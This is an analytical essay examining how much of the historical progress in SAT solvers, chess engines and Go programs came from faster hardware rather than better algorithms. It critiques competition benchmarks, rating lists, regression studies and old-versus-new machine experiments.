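The hardest formulas lie between these cases, near 4.26 clauses per variable. About half of them are satisfiable, and a solver may have to set many variables before it reaches a contradiction. Formulas with 426 clauses still have about 250,000 satisfying assignments on average, because a minority of them have very many.

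The organisers of the 2009 SAT Competition generated formulas at this ratio with 360 to 560 variables. They ran gNovelty+, the 2007 winner for random formulas, on 100 formulas of each size. They labelled those it solved as satisfiable and the rest as probably unsatisfiable, then chose ten of each. They also made much larger formulas at a ratio of 4.2, which are probably satisfiable. Contestants solved practically all of these in the first stage, so the organisers added even larger ones for the second. This was sensible for a contest, but a yearly count of solved instances would not have shown the progress that prompted the change.

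The formulas are new each time, so Grace could not compare individual instances. She compared the distribution of times for each type of formula instead, using the 25th and 75th percentiles (the times a quarter and three-quarters of the way up the sorted list). The median would have been a poor choice because a small change in the number of satisfiable formulas can change it greatly. Suppose satisfiable formulas take 2 seconds each and unsatisfiable ones take 200. In a sample of twenty, the median is 2 seconds if eleven are satisfiable and 200 if only nine are. The 25th percentile is 2 seconds and the 75th is 200 in both samples.

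Over 25 types of random formula, the 25th-percentile time fell by 12% a year and the 75th-percentile time by 29%. Both fell faster in the second interval, as with the industrial and handcrafted instances:

| | 2007–2009 | 2009–2011 | Both intervals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial and handcrafted | 13% | 36% | 19% |
| Random, 25th percentile | 6% | 31% | 12% |
| Random, 75th percentile | 23% | 45% | 29% |

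Grace's summary nevertheless puts the improvement at 5 to 15% a year, depending on the type of problem. Only one of the three overall rates in the table, 12%, falls within that range. Converting reductions in time to gains in speed does not explain the gap, because 19% less time means 23% more speed, which is further outside the range. Anyone who uses her SAT results should take them from the tables and state which group of instances they describe.

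### How organisers choose instances, and how developers tune to them

The 2009 organisers wanted 300 industrial instances, with 10% easy, 40% medium and 50% hard. They judged difficulty by the results of two winners from 2007 and the widely used solver MiniSat. No source could supply more than 30 instances. The final set had 144 hard instances, including 97 whose satisfiability the organisers did not know.

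If the organisers of every contest calibrate difficulty to the latest solvers, the share of instances solved may hardly change while the solvers improve. Comparing old and new solvers on one recent test set can instead overstate progress. Under the rules in the SAT Competition's *Benchmarks*, each team must submit 20 new instances, including at least ten that MiniSat, a solver from 2003, cannot solve within a minute but the team's own solver can solve within an hour. Choosing instances this way favours new solvers over MiniSat, so the gap between them overstates progress on the instances that people had in 2003.

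Tuning a solver to the test set adds another bias. A solver has many settings, such as how often it restarts and how many learned clauses it keeps. *The Configurable SAT Solver Challenge (CSSC)* (Hutter, Lindauer and colleagues) reports that most solvers let users adjust these settings to a particular family of instances. A developer who tries many settings on last year's test set and keeps the best will end up with some that help in general and some that help only on those instances.

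In *The SAT Museum*, Biere, Fleury and colleagues (2023) compare old and new solvers on the same machines. They consider it a major threat to their results that developers of newer solvers could practise on older test instances. The 2022 competition winner does better than the 2021 winner on the 2021 instances, which only the 2022 winner's developers could practise on. On the 2022 instances, which neither team had seen, the 2021 winner appears to do better.

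Grace argued that tuning to repeated instances probably had little effect on her data, because progress was greater on random formulas, which nobody can see in advance. Her tables show greater progress on random formulas only at the 75th percentile. At the 25th, progress was slower on random formulas than on the repeated instances. Different kinds of solver also tend to do well on the two groups, so a difference in progress between them is weak evidence for or against tuning.

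Contest organisers know about these problems and discussed them at a seminar in Germany in October 2025. *Competitions and Empirical Evaluations in Automated Reasoning*, the seminar report by Fichte, Järvisalo and colleagues, describes a panel which agreed that test sets often come from areas where existing tools already do well, or from a small group of contributors. A different mix of instances can change the ranking, and repeated use of the same ones encourages developers to fit their programs to them. Malte Helmert, who spoke about planning competitions, considered a planning problem no longer suitable for competitions once it had become public.

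Fresh instances are the main defence. Of the 400 instances in the 2025 main track, 184 were new and another 116 were older submissions that no contest had used. *SAT Competition 2024* (Heule, Iser and colleagues, 2024) reports that the organisers have also banned isomorphic instances. Two formulas are isomorphic if renaming the variables turns one into the other, so without the ban a team could submit the same problem several times. Before teams had to submit their solvers for the 2026 contest, the SAT Competition (2026) published the script that compiles the test set. These measures make a single contest fairer, but replacing most of the instances every year leaves fewer repeated ones for the kind of comparison Grace made.

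### Faults of chess rating lists

On the rating list run by the testing group CEGT, the top engines all lost about 200 points at the start of 2012. Other lists have similar faults. Graham Banks, who works on the CCRL list, told Grace that jumps in its top ratings towards 2013 most likely came from experiments with the rating method. The Swedish list SSDF moved to faster computers in 2008, just as a much stronger engine took first place, so its graph shows both gains as one jump.

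Researchers can avoid most of this by comparing old and new engines within one edition of a list. For example, Grace found that the best engine on the 2013 CCRL list was rated 256 points above Rybka 1.1, the best engine of 2006, with the same number of processors. CCRL still makes such comparisons possible. CCRL (2026) computed its May 2026 list for fast games from about 1.96 million games by 2,782 programs. All the games were played at time limits equivalent to two minutes plus one second a move on the same model of processor. All ratings in that edition share one scale, though an engine's rating may differ from its rating in an older edition.

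Developers often test a new version of an engine against the previous version, which tends to exaggerate the gain. The two versions evaluate positions in much the same way, so the new one detects nearly everything the old one does and a little more. The same change may be worth fewer points against an unrelated engine, which has different strengths. A large pool such as CCRL's reduces this effect because most opponents are unrelated, but the effect remains for engines that mainly play related engines.

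The choice of rating program also affects the ratings. In a forum discussion, *BayesianElo or Ordo ?*, a participant used two programs to rate the same few games among four players. The gap between the best and worst player was 667 points with Ordo and 249 with Bayeselo, which CCRL uses. Bayeselo pulls ratings closer together when there are few games, so the difference between the programs should be much smaller with hundreds of games per engine.

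Draws are harder to deal with. If two engines draw 90% of their games and the stronger one wins the rest, it scores 0.55, a lead of only 35 Elo points even though it never loses. On CCRL's May 2026 list, 45.9% of games were draws, and the share between the top engines is probably higher, because well-matched strong engines seldom make losing mistakes.

Bayeselo has a setting for how often equal players draw, and no single value is right for both weak engines, which rarely draw, and strong ones. In *CCRL question re bayeselo*, a 2023 forum discussion, Kaufman asked which value CCRL used, and Banks replied that it used the default. The group had tried other values, but its full database and a smaller version of it would in theory have needed different ones. Another participant thought that a value at which equals draw half their games would suit engines rated above about 2,700, while the default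 might suit the list as a whole.

Some testers leave draws out. In *what is the rating of engines when you do not count draws?*, Larry Kaufman describes a scale called WILO, which uses only wins and losses. If an engine wins 8 of 100 games, loses 2 and draws 90, its score of 0.53 gives a lead of 21 Elo points. On the WILO scale, the same engine scores 8 out of 10, which gives a lead of 241 points, more than ten times as large.

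Others choose starting positions that lead to fewer draws. CCRL's main lists use general openings, but it also publishes a list based on positions by the tester Stefan Pohl. Pohl explains in *CCRL Chess324 xxl Ratinglist* that kings and rooks start on their usual squares, the other pieces are rearranged, and each side has already made three small pawn moves. These positions make strong engines easier to tell apart, but a rating gap on this list isn't comparable with a gap of the same size on the main lists.

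Converting rating gains into doublings of computing power avoids part of the problem. Frequent draws shrink a new engine's rating lead over an old one, but they also shrink the rating gain the old engine gets from extra computing power. If both tests use the same openings, opponents and time limits, much of the distortion cancels out.

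## Estimating the hardware share from historical records

Over most of the historical record, programs became stronger while their machines became faster. The simplest way to separate the two gains is subtraction. A researcher takes the total improvement over some period, estimates how much faster machines alone would have contributed, and counts the rest as algorithmic. Suppose the best program gains G Elo points a year, a doubling of computing power is worth e points, and computing power doubles every T years. Then

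hardware share = e / (T × G)

Grace relied on this method because old results are easier to find than details of the machines that produced them. Even when nobody recorded which computer a program used, researchers know roughly how fast computers improved, and she thought they could often assume that programs ran on the best hardware of the day.

The remainder includes algorithmic progress, any drift in the rating scale, and any error in e or T. For example, an estimate of e that is too high makes algorithmic progress look too small.

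Subtraction also works only if the hardware and software gains are additive. Suppose an old engine is rated 2,000 on an old machine and 2,050 on a new machine, while a new engine is rated 2,100 and 2,180 on the same two machines. The total gain is 180 points. The new machine adds 50 points to the old engine's rating and 80 to the new engine's, so the hardware share is either 28% or 44%, depending on which engine the researcher uses.

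### Chess

Grace put the total improvement in chess at around 50 Elo points a year over four decades. Coles had calculated about 40 points a year from 1960 to the early 1990s. The Swedish SSDF list fits Grace's figure fairly well: its top rating rose from 1,631 in 1984 to 3,573 in 2020, or 54 points a year. Our World in Data's *Highest chess rating ever achieved by computers* (2024) takes most of its series from the same list. These ratings combine hardware and algorithmic progress, since the 1984 leader ran on a 4-megahertz processor and the 2020 leader on eight cores at 3,600 megahertz.

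Ken Thompson measured the effect of speed alone by matching versions of Belle that differed only in how many levels they searched. According to Grace, he found that each extra level added around 200 points between ratings of 1,400 and 2,000, and less above that. The best programs reached 2,000 in about 1980. If an extra level requires a sixfold gain in speed, 200 points per level is about 77 points per doubling of speed.

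The early self-play experiments were small. *A New Self-Play Experiment in Computer Chess* (Heinz, 2000) lists average gains of 246 and 217 points per level for Belle, from matches of only 20 games. If one version scores 15 out of 20, the 95% confidence interval for its expected score runs from 0.56 to 0.94, which is a lead of about 40 to 480 Elo points. Similar experiments with two other programs gave 109 and 156 points per doubling. Heinz considered none of the early results statistically reliable and thought that detecting diminishing returns would take at least 1,000 games per match. Testing programs against copies of themselves also tends to exaggerate gains.

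Heinz then ran 17,150 games between versions of Fritz 6, a leading commercial engine, at depths of 5 to 12 levels. As the depth increased, the version that searched one level deeper won fewer games and drew more, while its share of losses stayed about the same. The results showed diminishing returns from extra depth with 95% confidence. A doubling was therefore probably worth more to the engines of 1980 than to those of 2010, so a single value of e for four decades is only a rough average.

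Levy and Newborn tried to confirm their estimate of 200 points per level using historical ratings. Between 1978 and 1989, the best programs gained about 200 points for each extra level that faster hardware let them search. But as Grace pointed out, this supports the estimate only if software hardly improved in those eleven years, which she found implausible. Most of those programs were also rated above 2,000 points already, where Belle's gains had begun to shrink.

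Estimates for later engines are lower. Grace estimated from ratings of Rybka on different machines that doubling the number of processors added 30 to 60 points. According to chess forum folklore, doubling a processor's speed added 60 points and doubling the number of processors added 40. Doubling the number adds less because programs cannot divide the work perfectly. A participant in the forum discussion *Diminishing returns of increasing search depth* estimated that doubling thinking time added around 70 points and predicted that this gain would fall to 50 by 2017.

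Comparing engines on equal hardware isolates the contribution of software, which provides a check on estimates of the hardware share. On the CCRL list, the best engine of 2013 was 256 points ahead of Rybka 1.1 from 2006, a gain of about 37 points a year from software alone. Rybka 4.1, a later version of the same engine, was a little over 200 points ahead of Rybka 1.1. Grace did not want to extend this rate to earlier decades because of the single jump in those years. She concluded only that it would be surprising if hardware accounted for virtually all past progress.

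### How much the inputs matter

With a total gain of 50 Elo points a year, the hardware share comes out as follows:

| Value of a doubling | Doubling every 18 months | Doubling every two years |
|---|---|---|
| 30 points | 40% | 30% |
| 60 points | 80% | 60% |
| 77 points (Belle, at 200 per level) | 103% | 77% |
| 100 points | 133% | 100% |

A share above 100% would mean that programmers had made engines weaker, so at least one input in those cells must be wrong for the period as a whole. The range from 30% to 80% is hard to narrow because all the inputs in the top two rows are reasonable. The total rate of progress is also uncertain. If it was 40 points a year, Coles's figure, then a hardware gain of 60 points every 18 months would explain all of it.

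Grace called the estimates "very noisy" but consistent with hardware accounting for about half of the progress in chess. The figures in the table are equally consistent with a third or three-quarters.

The uncertainty grows when a forecaster converts the remainder into doublings. If doubling machine speed adds 30 points and speed doubles every two years, algorithms contribute 35 points a year, equivalent to a doubling about every 10 months. If a doubling adds 60 points and takes 18 months, algorithms contribute 10 points a year, equivalent to a doubling every six years. This difference matters a great deal for Grace's question of how long an intelligence explosion would take.

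### Go

Go players measure differences in strength in handicap stones, which the weaker player places on the board before the game begins. A difference of one amateur rank is roughly one stone. Grace estimated that Go programs had improved by about a stone a year for three decades.

Some of her evidence comes from the Ing Cup, a computer tournament that ran until 2000. The winning program played strong young trainees for prizes that grew as the handicap shrank. The handicap at which programs could win fell by a little under a stone a year, but unevenly. It dropped from 17 stones to 13 in one year and didn't change over another three years. Ratings on the KGS server show about the same rate for later years, with Zen19, one of the best programs there, gaining close to one rank a year.

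Grace estimated the effect of hardware using two experiments that varied the number of playouts. Petr Baudiš and Jean-loup Gailly gave their program Pachi more and more playouts per move and measured its strength against another program. Each doubling added less strength than the last. Extra playouts helped even less on clusters of computers without fast shared memory, so a cluster's processor count overstates how much the cluster strengthens a Go program.

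A 2008 study by Don Dailey found a similar pattern with MoGo, then one of the best programs, and the much weaker FatMan. He gave FatMan 1,024 playouts and MoGo 64, a difference of four doublings, so that they started about equal, and then doubled both repeatedly. Each doubling added about 100 points, though the gains shrank as the programs got stronger. In the middle of the range, a program had about a 65% chance of beating a copy of itself that had half the computing power.

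The hardware share then depends on how many Elo points a stone is worth. If a stone is worth 100 points, a doubling every two years explains 50% of the yearly progress of one stone, and a doubling every 18 months explains 67%. If a stone is worth 150 points, the shares are 33% and 44%. Grace's conclusion that hardware accounts for around half of progress in Go is therefore plausible but not much firmer than the one for chess. Dailey's games also used a small 9 by 9 board, whereas the rate of one stone a year is for the full-size board.

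People could also connect a program to KGS from any computer, and they tended to use better ones for important tournaments. The ratings may therefore reflect jumps in hardware that a steady doubling time doesn't account for.

### The Swedish list in 2008

At the end of 2007, Rybka 2.3.1 led the SSDF list with 2,935 points. A year later, Deep Rybka 3 led with 3,238. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* equates this jump to four years of ordinary progress and finds no larger jump between 1984 and 2018.

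The list's keepers had changed their machines at the same time. The new machines had processors twice as fast, four cores instead of one, and a 64-bit operating system instead of a 32-bit one. Someone with only this list could attribute all 303 points to the machines or all of them to the engine, and either explanation would fit the dates.

Grace used outside evidence to separate the hardware gain from the software gain. The average program on the list gained 120 points from the change of machines, which leaves about 183 for the new engine. The CCRL and CEGT lists also had large jumps at around that time, without a change of hardware, but their jumps were roughly 120 points smaller than the Swedish list's. *CCRL update (26th September 2008)* also reported that Rybka 3 was 200 points ahead of its closest rivals at Fischer Random chess, which shuffles the pieces' starting squares. That lead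 came from software, although it was measured against rivals rather than the previous Rybka.

Dividing the 120 points further is much harder. Going from one core to four is two doublings, which by Grace's estimate adds 60 to 120 points, and the 64-bit system added about 30. That leaves at most 30 points, and possibly none, for doubling the processor speed, which forum folklore puts at 60.

Subtracting an assumed hardware gain can give the wrong answer even without a coincidence of this kind, as the years before the jump show. From 2001 to 2007, every year-end leader of the list ran on the same type of 1,200-megahertz machine, so none of the 226-point rise in the top rating, about 38 points a year, came from faster hardware. A researcher who assumed that hardware added the usual 60 points every 18 months would subtract 40 points a year and wrongly conclude that algorithms had made no progress.

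From the end of 2001 to the end of 2008, the top rating rose by 529 points. If the new machines contributed 120 of those points, the hardware share was 23%. Using the forum values for speed and processors, plus 30 points for the 64-bit system, raises their contribution to 170 points and the share to 32%. Both shares are below Grace's estimate of half, but the period ends with an exceptionally strong new engine, so a different end year would change them considerably.

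### Relating performance to computing power

A researcher who knows which machine each program used does not have to assume a doubling time. Neil Thompson, who worked with Sherry on the survey of algorithm families (and is not the Ken Thompson of Belle), collected such data with two colleagues. Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, start from a production function, the formula economists use to relate inputs to output:

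Y = A × L^α × K^β × IT^γ

Here Y is performance, L is labour, K is capital other than computers, IT is computing power, and A is productivity, which includes better algorithms. The exponents describe how much each input matters. The paper argues that labour and other capital changed little compared with computing power and algorithms, so changes in performance come almost entirely from IT and A.

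For the two games, the main analysis fits a straight line:

Elo rating = a + b × log₁₀(computing power)

The slope b is the number of rating points associated with a tenfold increase in computing power. The fit's R² is the share of the variation in ratings that the line accounts for. The authors attribute the rest to all other factors, including algorithmic improvements that do not depend on computing power.

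The chess data begin with Alex Bernstein's program of 1957 and end with Komodo in 2019. The ratings come from games against humans up to 2006 and from the World Computer Chess Championship after that. The Go ratings come from the ranks of human opponents and the handicaps they gave. The Go analysis starts in 1990, because little information about earlier machines survives. Thompson and colleagues applied the same approach to three areas of practical importance:

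| Area | Observations | Gain with ten times the computing power | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 31 | 242 Elo points | 88% |
| Go | 104 | 246 Elo points | 49% |
| Temperature forecasts, 3 to 7 days ahead | 18 to 22 | Error smaller by about 0.3 °F | 73–94% |
| Protein folding | 5 | 6.7 points on a scale of 0 to 100 | 87% |
| Oil exploration by BP | 33 | 43 percentage points more successful wells | 85% |

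Thompson and colleagues conclude that computing power accounts for half or more of the improvement in these areas. The slopes for chess and Go are equivalent to 73 and 74 points per doubling of computing power, and the chess figure is close to the one from Belle.

The percentages in the last column are R² values, which measure how closely the programs lie to the line, not shares of progress in Grace's sense. If two programs with equal computing power have very different ratings, R² falls, even if the trend over time stays the same. In Go, computing power grew by a factor of about 1.95 a year, which at 246 points per tenfold increase comes to 71 points a year. Ratings rose by 84 points a year, over a somewhat longer period. By this calculation, computing power would explain about 85% of the trend in Go, not 49%. In chess, the same calculation gives 34 of 37.6 points a year, or 90%, which happens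 to be close to R². For oil, the authors had already removed the trend over time, because easy wells run out, so its 85% refers only to the variation that remained.

Using the logarithm of the Elo rating, as the authors' production function requires, lowers R² to 80% in chess and raises it to 63% in Go. Plain ratings make more sense for games, because only differences between ratings are meaningful, and the logarithms depend on where the scale starts.

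They measure chess computing power by the number of positions a program examines per second. The regression therefore counts any saving in the work per position as extra computing power. Adding useful chess knowledge that is slow to compute lowers the number but may still make the program stronger.

Growth in computing power can also come from larger budgets. Deep Blue used 480 specialised processors, and MoGo's developers turned to supercomputers in 2008. In chess, the cost of the systems peaked with the matches against Kasparov in 1996 and 1997 and then fell. In Go, it reached a new peak with AlphaGo in 2016, which helps explain why computing power in Go doubled about once a year, faster than the computing power available for a fixed sum of money. The Go measure is also based on the machines' speed, so it excludes the computation used to train later programs.

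### When algorithms and computing power rise together

The most serious problem is that algorithms and computing power both improve with time. Suppose computing power in chess grows tenfold every seven years, about the rate Thompson and colleagues found. Suppose also that each tenfold increase adds only 100 rating points and that better algorithms add a steady 20 points a year. Over seven years, ratings rise by 100 points from computing power and 140 from algorithms. A regression on computing power alone attributes all 240 points to it, with an R² close to 100%, although its true share is 42%. Thompson and colleagues' estimate was almost exactly 240 points, so their main result is consistent with both this history and one in which computing power produced nearly all the improvement.

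In their data, the year alone explains 88% of the variation in the logarithm of computing power among chess programs and 74% among Go programs. In chess, a regression on computing power is therefore not very different from a regression on the year.

Thompson and colleagues defend a causal interpretation mainly by pointing to experiments in the five fields. US government forecasters, for example, can let a one-hour calculation run for two hours to test whether a computer twice as fast would help. They also argue that organisations would hardly have spent hundreds of millions of dollars on larger machines without good reason to expect better results. Both arguments support the claim that computing power helps, which few people would dispute, but they don't establish that a tenfold increase is worth 242 points rather than 100. Thompson and colleagues also describe their estimate as implicitly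 including the algorithm changes needed to use more computing power, which makes it even less suitable for splitting progress into two separate parts.

They did run a check that removes steady trends by comparing the change in rating between successive observations with the change in computing power. If algorithms improve steadily, they add a similar amount to every change, so their effect is no longer included in the slope. In Go, the slope fell only from 246 to 209 points, with a standard error of 37. In chess, it fell from 242 to 93, with a standard error of 55, and R² fell to 3%. The chess result is not distinguishable from zero at the 5% level. If the 93-point estimate is correct, computing power contributed 13 points a year, about a third of the total, instead of 34.

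The chess check is too noisy to support that figure either. It uses 82 observations, whereas the main regression uses 31, so the drop may partly reflect different data. The fit's typical error is 1,767 points, nearly as much as the leaders of the Swedish list gained from 1984 to 2020. The check also depends on new hardware having an immediate effect, but programmers may need years to make full use of a new machine. The Go estimate may have held up better because computing power in the Go data depended less on the year. The historical chess record has little variation in computing power that is independent of the year, but researchers can create it by running old and new engines with the same computing power.

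## Running old and new SAT solvers on old and new machines

Researchers can vary the SAT solver and the machine separately because many old solvers still run and some computers from the 1990s still work. Testing an old and a new solver on both an old and a new machine gives four combinations. By comparing them, researchers can measure how much each improvement helped alone and how much it helped once the other was in place, which they can't determine from a historical record.

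### The Time Leap Challenge

*A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving* (Fichte, Hecher and Szeider, 2020) compared new solvers on an old computer with old solvers on a new computer. The old computer, from 1999, had a Pentium III processor running at 467 megahertz. The new one, from 2019, had a Xeon running at 2,600 megahertz. Each solver had 900 seconds and 512 megabytes of memory for each of 200 instances.

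An extended version of the paper, from February 2021, replaced some of the original solvers. All six solvers in this version use clause learning:

| Solver | Year | Solved on the 1999 machine | Solved on the 2019 machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jerusat | 2003 | 38 | 71 |
| siege_v3 | 2003 | 43 | 96 |
| Forklift | 2003 | 43 | 105 |
| Glucose | 2016 | 105 | 188 |
| CaDiCaL | 2019 | 100 | 184 |
| MapleSat19 | 2019 | 72 | 187 |

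On average, the new solvers on the old machine solved 92 instances, and the old solvers on the new machine solved 91. Fichte and colleagues concluded that algorithms had mattered at least as much as hardware. But the difference is less than two instances, and it reverses if we credit each group with every instance that any of its solvers solved, a measure called the virtual best solver. By that measure, the old solvers on the new machine solved 134 instances, and the new solvers on the old machine solved 124.

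### What the design favours

The two machines are 20 years apart, but the old and new solvers are only 13 to 16 years apart, so hardware had more time to improve. Fichte and colleagues looked for older solvers but rejected GRASP because of a bug in how it reads formulas, and zChaff, from 2001, because it gave nine wrong answers.

They also chose solvers partly by their results on modern hardware, which probably helped the team with the new machine too. They preferred version 3 of siege to version 1 because it solved about 12 more instances on modern hardware, and Glucose to Lingeling because it solved about ten more. Someone choosing a solver for the Pentium might have picked a 2013 version of Lingeling, which solved 85 instances on it, over MapleSat19, which solved 72.

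The test set, however, favours software. Fichte and colleagues needed instances that the old solvers had a chance of solving but that were not trivial for the new ones. A collection from 1992–93 was too easy, since Glucose solved almost all of it in less than a second per instance. Many recent competition instances were too large for the old computer. They used a set that other researchers had selected from the 2009 and 2012 competitions. Unlike developers in 2003, developers of the new solvers could practise on these instances. Leaving out the largest modern instances also hides any progress that requires both a new solver and a new machine.

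The memory limit matches a typical computer of about 2002, so the solvers could not use most of the new machine's 128 gigabytes. This probably made little difference on these instances, because doubling the limit for some solvers hardly changed their results. Restricting each solver to one processor core may matter more, because much of the hardware progress of those two decades went into additional cores. The new machine's clock speed is only 5.6 times that of the old one, or about 2.5 doublings, although its processor also does more in each clock cycle.

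Additional cores help SAT solvers, but much less than proportionally. SAtRes' *Our FLoC 2026* (2026), a news post by the group behind the parallel solver Mallob, reports that in the 2026 competition Mallob solved 300 instances on 32 cores with up to 1,000 seconds for each, and 301 on 800 cores with up to 200 seconds. The main-track winner solved 276 on a single core with up to 5,000 seconds. If all three tracks used the same instances, the 800 cores had 32 times as much total processor time as the single core but solved only 9% more instances, and their main advantage was a much shorter wait.

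The first version of the experiment included GRASP and zChaff but did not check the solvers' answers. Biere and colleagues found that zChaff had reported an unsatisfiable formula as satisfiable within 0.1 seconds, without making a single choice. They called the experiment "bogus" and argued that correcting such errors made the new solvers look much better.

The extended version checks the solvers' answers and replaces GRASP and zChaff. The stronger replacements raised the old solvers' average on the new machine from 80 to 91, while the new solvers' average on the old machine fell from 94 to 92, narrowing the gap between the teams. Biere and colleagues' other complaint, that the experiment used few solvers and an unusual test set, still applies.

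### Dividing a joint gain

Averaging over each group of three solvers gives four numbers, from which one can calculate the gains:

| | 1999 machine | 2019 machine | Gain from the new machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old solvers | 41.3 | 90.7 | 49.3 |
| New solvers | 92.3 | 186.3 | 94.0 |
| Gain from the new solvers | 51.0 | 95.7 | |

The new machine alone adds 49 instances and the new solvers alone add 51, for a total of 100, but together they add 145. The other 45 require both, so the data give no basis for attributing them to either one. If hardware improved first, it would get credit for 49 of the 145 instances, or 34%. If software improved first, hardware would get credit for 94, or 65%.

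One way to settle on a single figure is to average over the two orders. This is the Shapley value, which the game theorist Lloyd Shapley proposed for dividing a group's winnings among its members. Each member receives the average of what they add over all the orders in which the group could form. Fichte and colleagues did not calculate it, but their results give

hardware: (49.3 + 94.0) / 2 = 71.7 instances, or 49%

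software: (51.0 + 95.7) / 2 = 73.3 instances, or 51%

With only two causes, the method gives each its separate gain plus half of the 45 instances that depend on both. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* applies the same method to image classification and attributes about 45% of progress to computing power, 45% to algorithms and 10% to data.

The near-even split between hardware and software for SAT is only approximate. Pairing each old solver with each new one gives hardware shares from 39%, for Jerusat and Glucose, to 61%, for Forklift and MapleSat19. The first version's averages (53, 80, 94 and 191) give hardware 45% and software 55%. With virtual best solvers, hardware's share is 53%.

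Splitting the 45 instances equally is also a convention, and it doesn't tell a forecaster how much progress would have been lost if either computers or solvers had stopped improving. According to the table, if computers had stopped improving in 1999, the new solvers would have solved 92 instances instead of 186, losing 65% of the total gain. If solvers had stopped improving in 2003 instead, the loss would have been 66%. The two losses add up to more than 100% because both include the 45 instances that needed both improvements.

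Even the 65% may be too high, because developers without faster machines would have written different solvers. Similarly, Fichte and colleagues were reluctant to invite others to repeat the contest because they expected developers to optimise their solvers for the old hardware, which would make the comparison unfair to the old solvers.

### Why solvers and machines interact

Some of this interaction may come from counting solved instances. Suppose the new machine and the new solvers each speed up every instance tenfold. Measured in doublings of speed, the two gains add. The number of solved instances could still rise from 41 to 91 with the first improvement and from 91 to 186 with the second, if more instances needed both speedups than needed only one.

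Taken together as virtual best solvers, the old solvers solved 53 instances on the old machine and the new solvers solved 198 on the new one, a gain of 145. The new machine alone added 81 instances and the new solvers alone added 71, for a sum of 152. There is no extra gain from combining them here, probably because 198 is so close to the limit of 200.

Other results are harder to explain by the scale. Glucose and MapleSat19 solved 188 and 187 instances on the new machine, but on the old machine MapleSat19 solved 33 fewer than Glucose. That gap would be surprising if the old machine slowed every solver by the same factor, though the two solvers may have had different numbers of instances close to the time limit. MapleSat19 had won the 2019 competition, which was run on modern machines. Lingeling shows a similar pattern. Its 2019 version solved 8 fewer instances than its 2013 version on the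 new machine and 18 fewer on the old one.

Fichte and colleagues had no good explanation for this. They considered whether MapleSat19 ran out of memory, because it keeps records of learned clauses even after deleting them, but they found no sign that it had. They suspected that the newer solvers' data structures, their rules for learning and restarting, and strong tuning to modern hardware might contribute. A solver spends much of its time looking up clauses, and a processor with a large cache (fast memory close to the cores) can do more of these lookups without waiting for main memory. A data structure that suits a large cache may work badly with a small one. Any speedup that depends on the large cache is an adaptation to hardware, because it appears only on machines like those the developers used.

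Better algorithms can also make faster machines more useful without any tuning. Fichte and colleagues tested solvers of different generations that the computer scientist Donald Knuth had written in a uniform style, without special hardware tricks. His DPLL solver, which backtracks but does not learn clauses, solved 6 instances on both machines. His clause-learning solver solved 30 on the old machine and 98 on the new one. The DPLL solver must have run much faster on the new machine too, but its search grows so quickly with the difficulty of an instance that it still solved no more instances within the time limit. For these two programs, the new machine accounts for 74% of the joint gain if it is added after clause learning, but none of it if it is added before.

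### The SAT Museum

Biere and colleagues kept the machine fixed and compared many more solvers. For their SAT Museum, they collected 24 solvers, mostly competition winners from 1992 to 2022, and ran them on a 2016 processor model with a limit of 5,000 seconds per instance. They used the test sets of six competitions, those of 2002, 2011 and 2019 to 2022.

Many of the old programs needed repairs. Some had fixed limits on the length of their input, and others didn't work properly on 64-bit machines. In *The Art of Igniting the SAT Revolution*, a talk about the project, Biere, Fleury and colleagues (2023) counted 9,758 lines of patches. After the repairs, no two solvers gave contradictory answers on any of the six test sets.

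The talk lists how many instances each solver solved. Here are some of the results:

| Solver | 2011 set (300 instances) | 2020 set (400) | 2022 set (400) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRASP, 1997 | 35 | 14 | 7 |
| BerkMin, 2003 | 125 | 47 | 77 |
| SatELite-GTI, 2005 | 156 | 83 | 148 |
| MiniSat, 2008 | 193 | 112 | 190 |
| Lingeling, 2014 | 203 | 162 | 205 |
| Maple-COMSPS, 2016 | 217 | 179 | 237 |
| MapleSat19, 2019 | 235 | 206 | 245 |
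| Kissat, 2020 | 242 | 248 | 276 |
| Kissat-MAB-HyWalk, 2022 | 249 | 277 | 281 |

Every solver ran on a modern machine, so the gains include adaptation to hardware. In the Time Leap Challenge, the comparable software gain is 96 instances on the new machine, almost twice the gain of 51 on the old one.

Laurent Simon, one of the founders of the modern competitions, had argued that recent test sets might favour new solvers and that the 2011 set might not show the same progress. The 2022 winner did have a much smaller lead over MiniSat on the 2011 set, where it solved 56 more instances, than on the 2020 set, where it solved 165 more. But MiniSat solved almost two-thirds of the 2011 set, which left less room for improvement.

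Progress looks different when measured by the reduction in failures. The 2022 winner had 52% fewer failures than MiniSat on the 2011 set, and between 35% and 57% fewer on the other five. Biere and colleagues were right that the older set shows similar progress, at least by this measure. The 2002 set is too easy to show differences between recent solvers, since the winners from 2019 to 2022 each solved exactly 80 of its 100 instances.

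Biere and colleagues describe slow improvement in most years, with a jump every three to five years. One jump came around 2006 with preprocessing, which simplifies a formula before the search begins. In the earlier example of clause learning, the variable v occurs only in (not u or not v) and (v or w). Resolution combines these into (not u or w), and a preprocessor can replace both clauses with this one, which eliminates v. Later solvers also simplify the formula during the search.

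Preprocessing may explain only part of that jump. SatELite-GTI, the 2005 winner, combined a preprocessor with MiniSat. It solved 13 more instances of the 2022 set than the 2005 MiniSat did alone, but 23 fewer of the 2021 set. Both solved far more than BerkMin, so other changes in MiniSat must have produced much of the improvement over 2003.

The second jump comes in 2016 on the older test sets and after 2019 on the newest. The 2016 winner alternated between periods with few restarts, which suit satisfiable instances, and periods with many, which suit unsatisfiable ones. Later solvers eliminated variables more aggressively and added local search, which starts from a complete assignment and changes one variable at a time. Biere and colleagues left a closer study of the causes for later work.

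### Has there been a breakthrough since the early 2000s?

Biere and colleagues built the museum partly to refute a claim that there had been "no major performance breakthrough" in SAT solving for nearly two decades. They attribute the claim to João Marques-Silva, in a 2019 talk, and Karem Sakallah, at a 2023 seminar.

If the claim means that performance has barely improved, the museum's results contradict it. On the 2022 test set, BerkMin solved 77 instances and the 2022 winner solved 281. However, solvers gained 113 of the 204 additional instances in the five years up to MiniSat's 2008 version, and only 91 in the following 14 years. All the later winners still use clause learning, so the claim could still hold if "breakthrough" means a new basic method.

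The later progress looks even smaller in the Time Leap data. On the old machine, the solvers of 2003 averaged 41 instances, the 2008 version of MiniSat solved 83, and the solvers of 2016 to 2019 averaged 92. More than four-fifths of the gain came by 2008. The limit of 200 instances can't explain this, since none of these solvers came near it. Some of the progress after 2008 may have come from making better use of newer machines, which would improve the museum's results but not those on a Pentium III.

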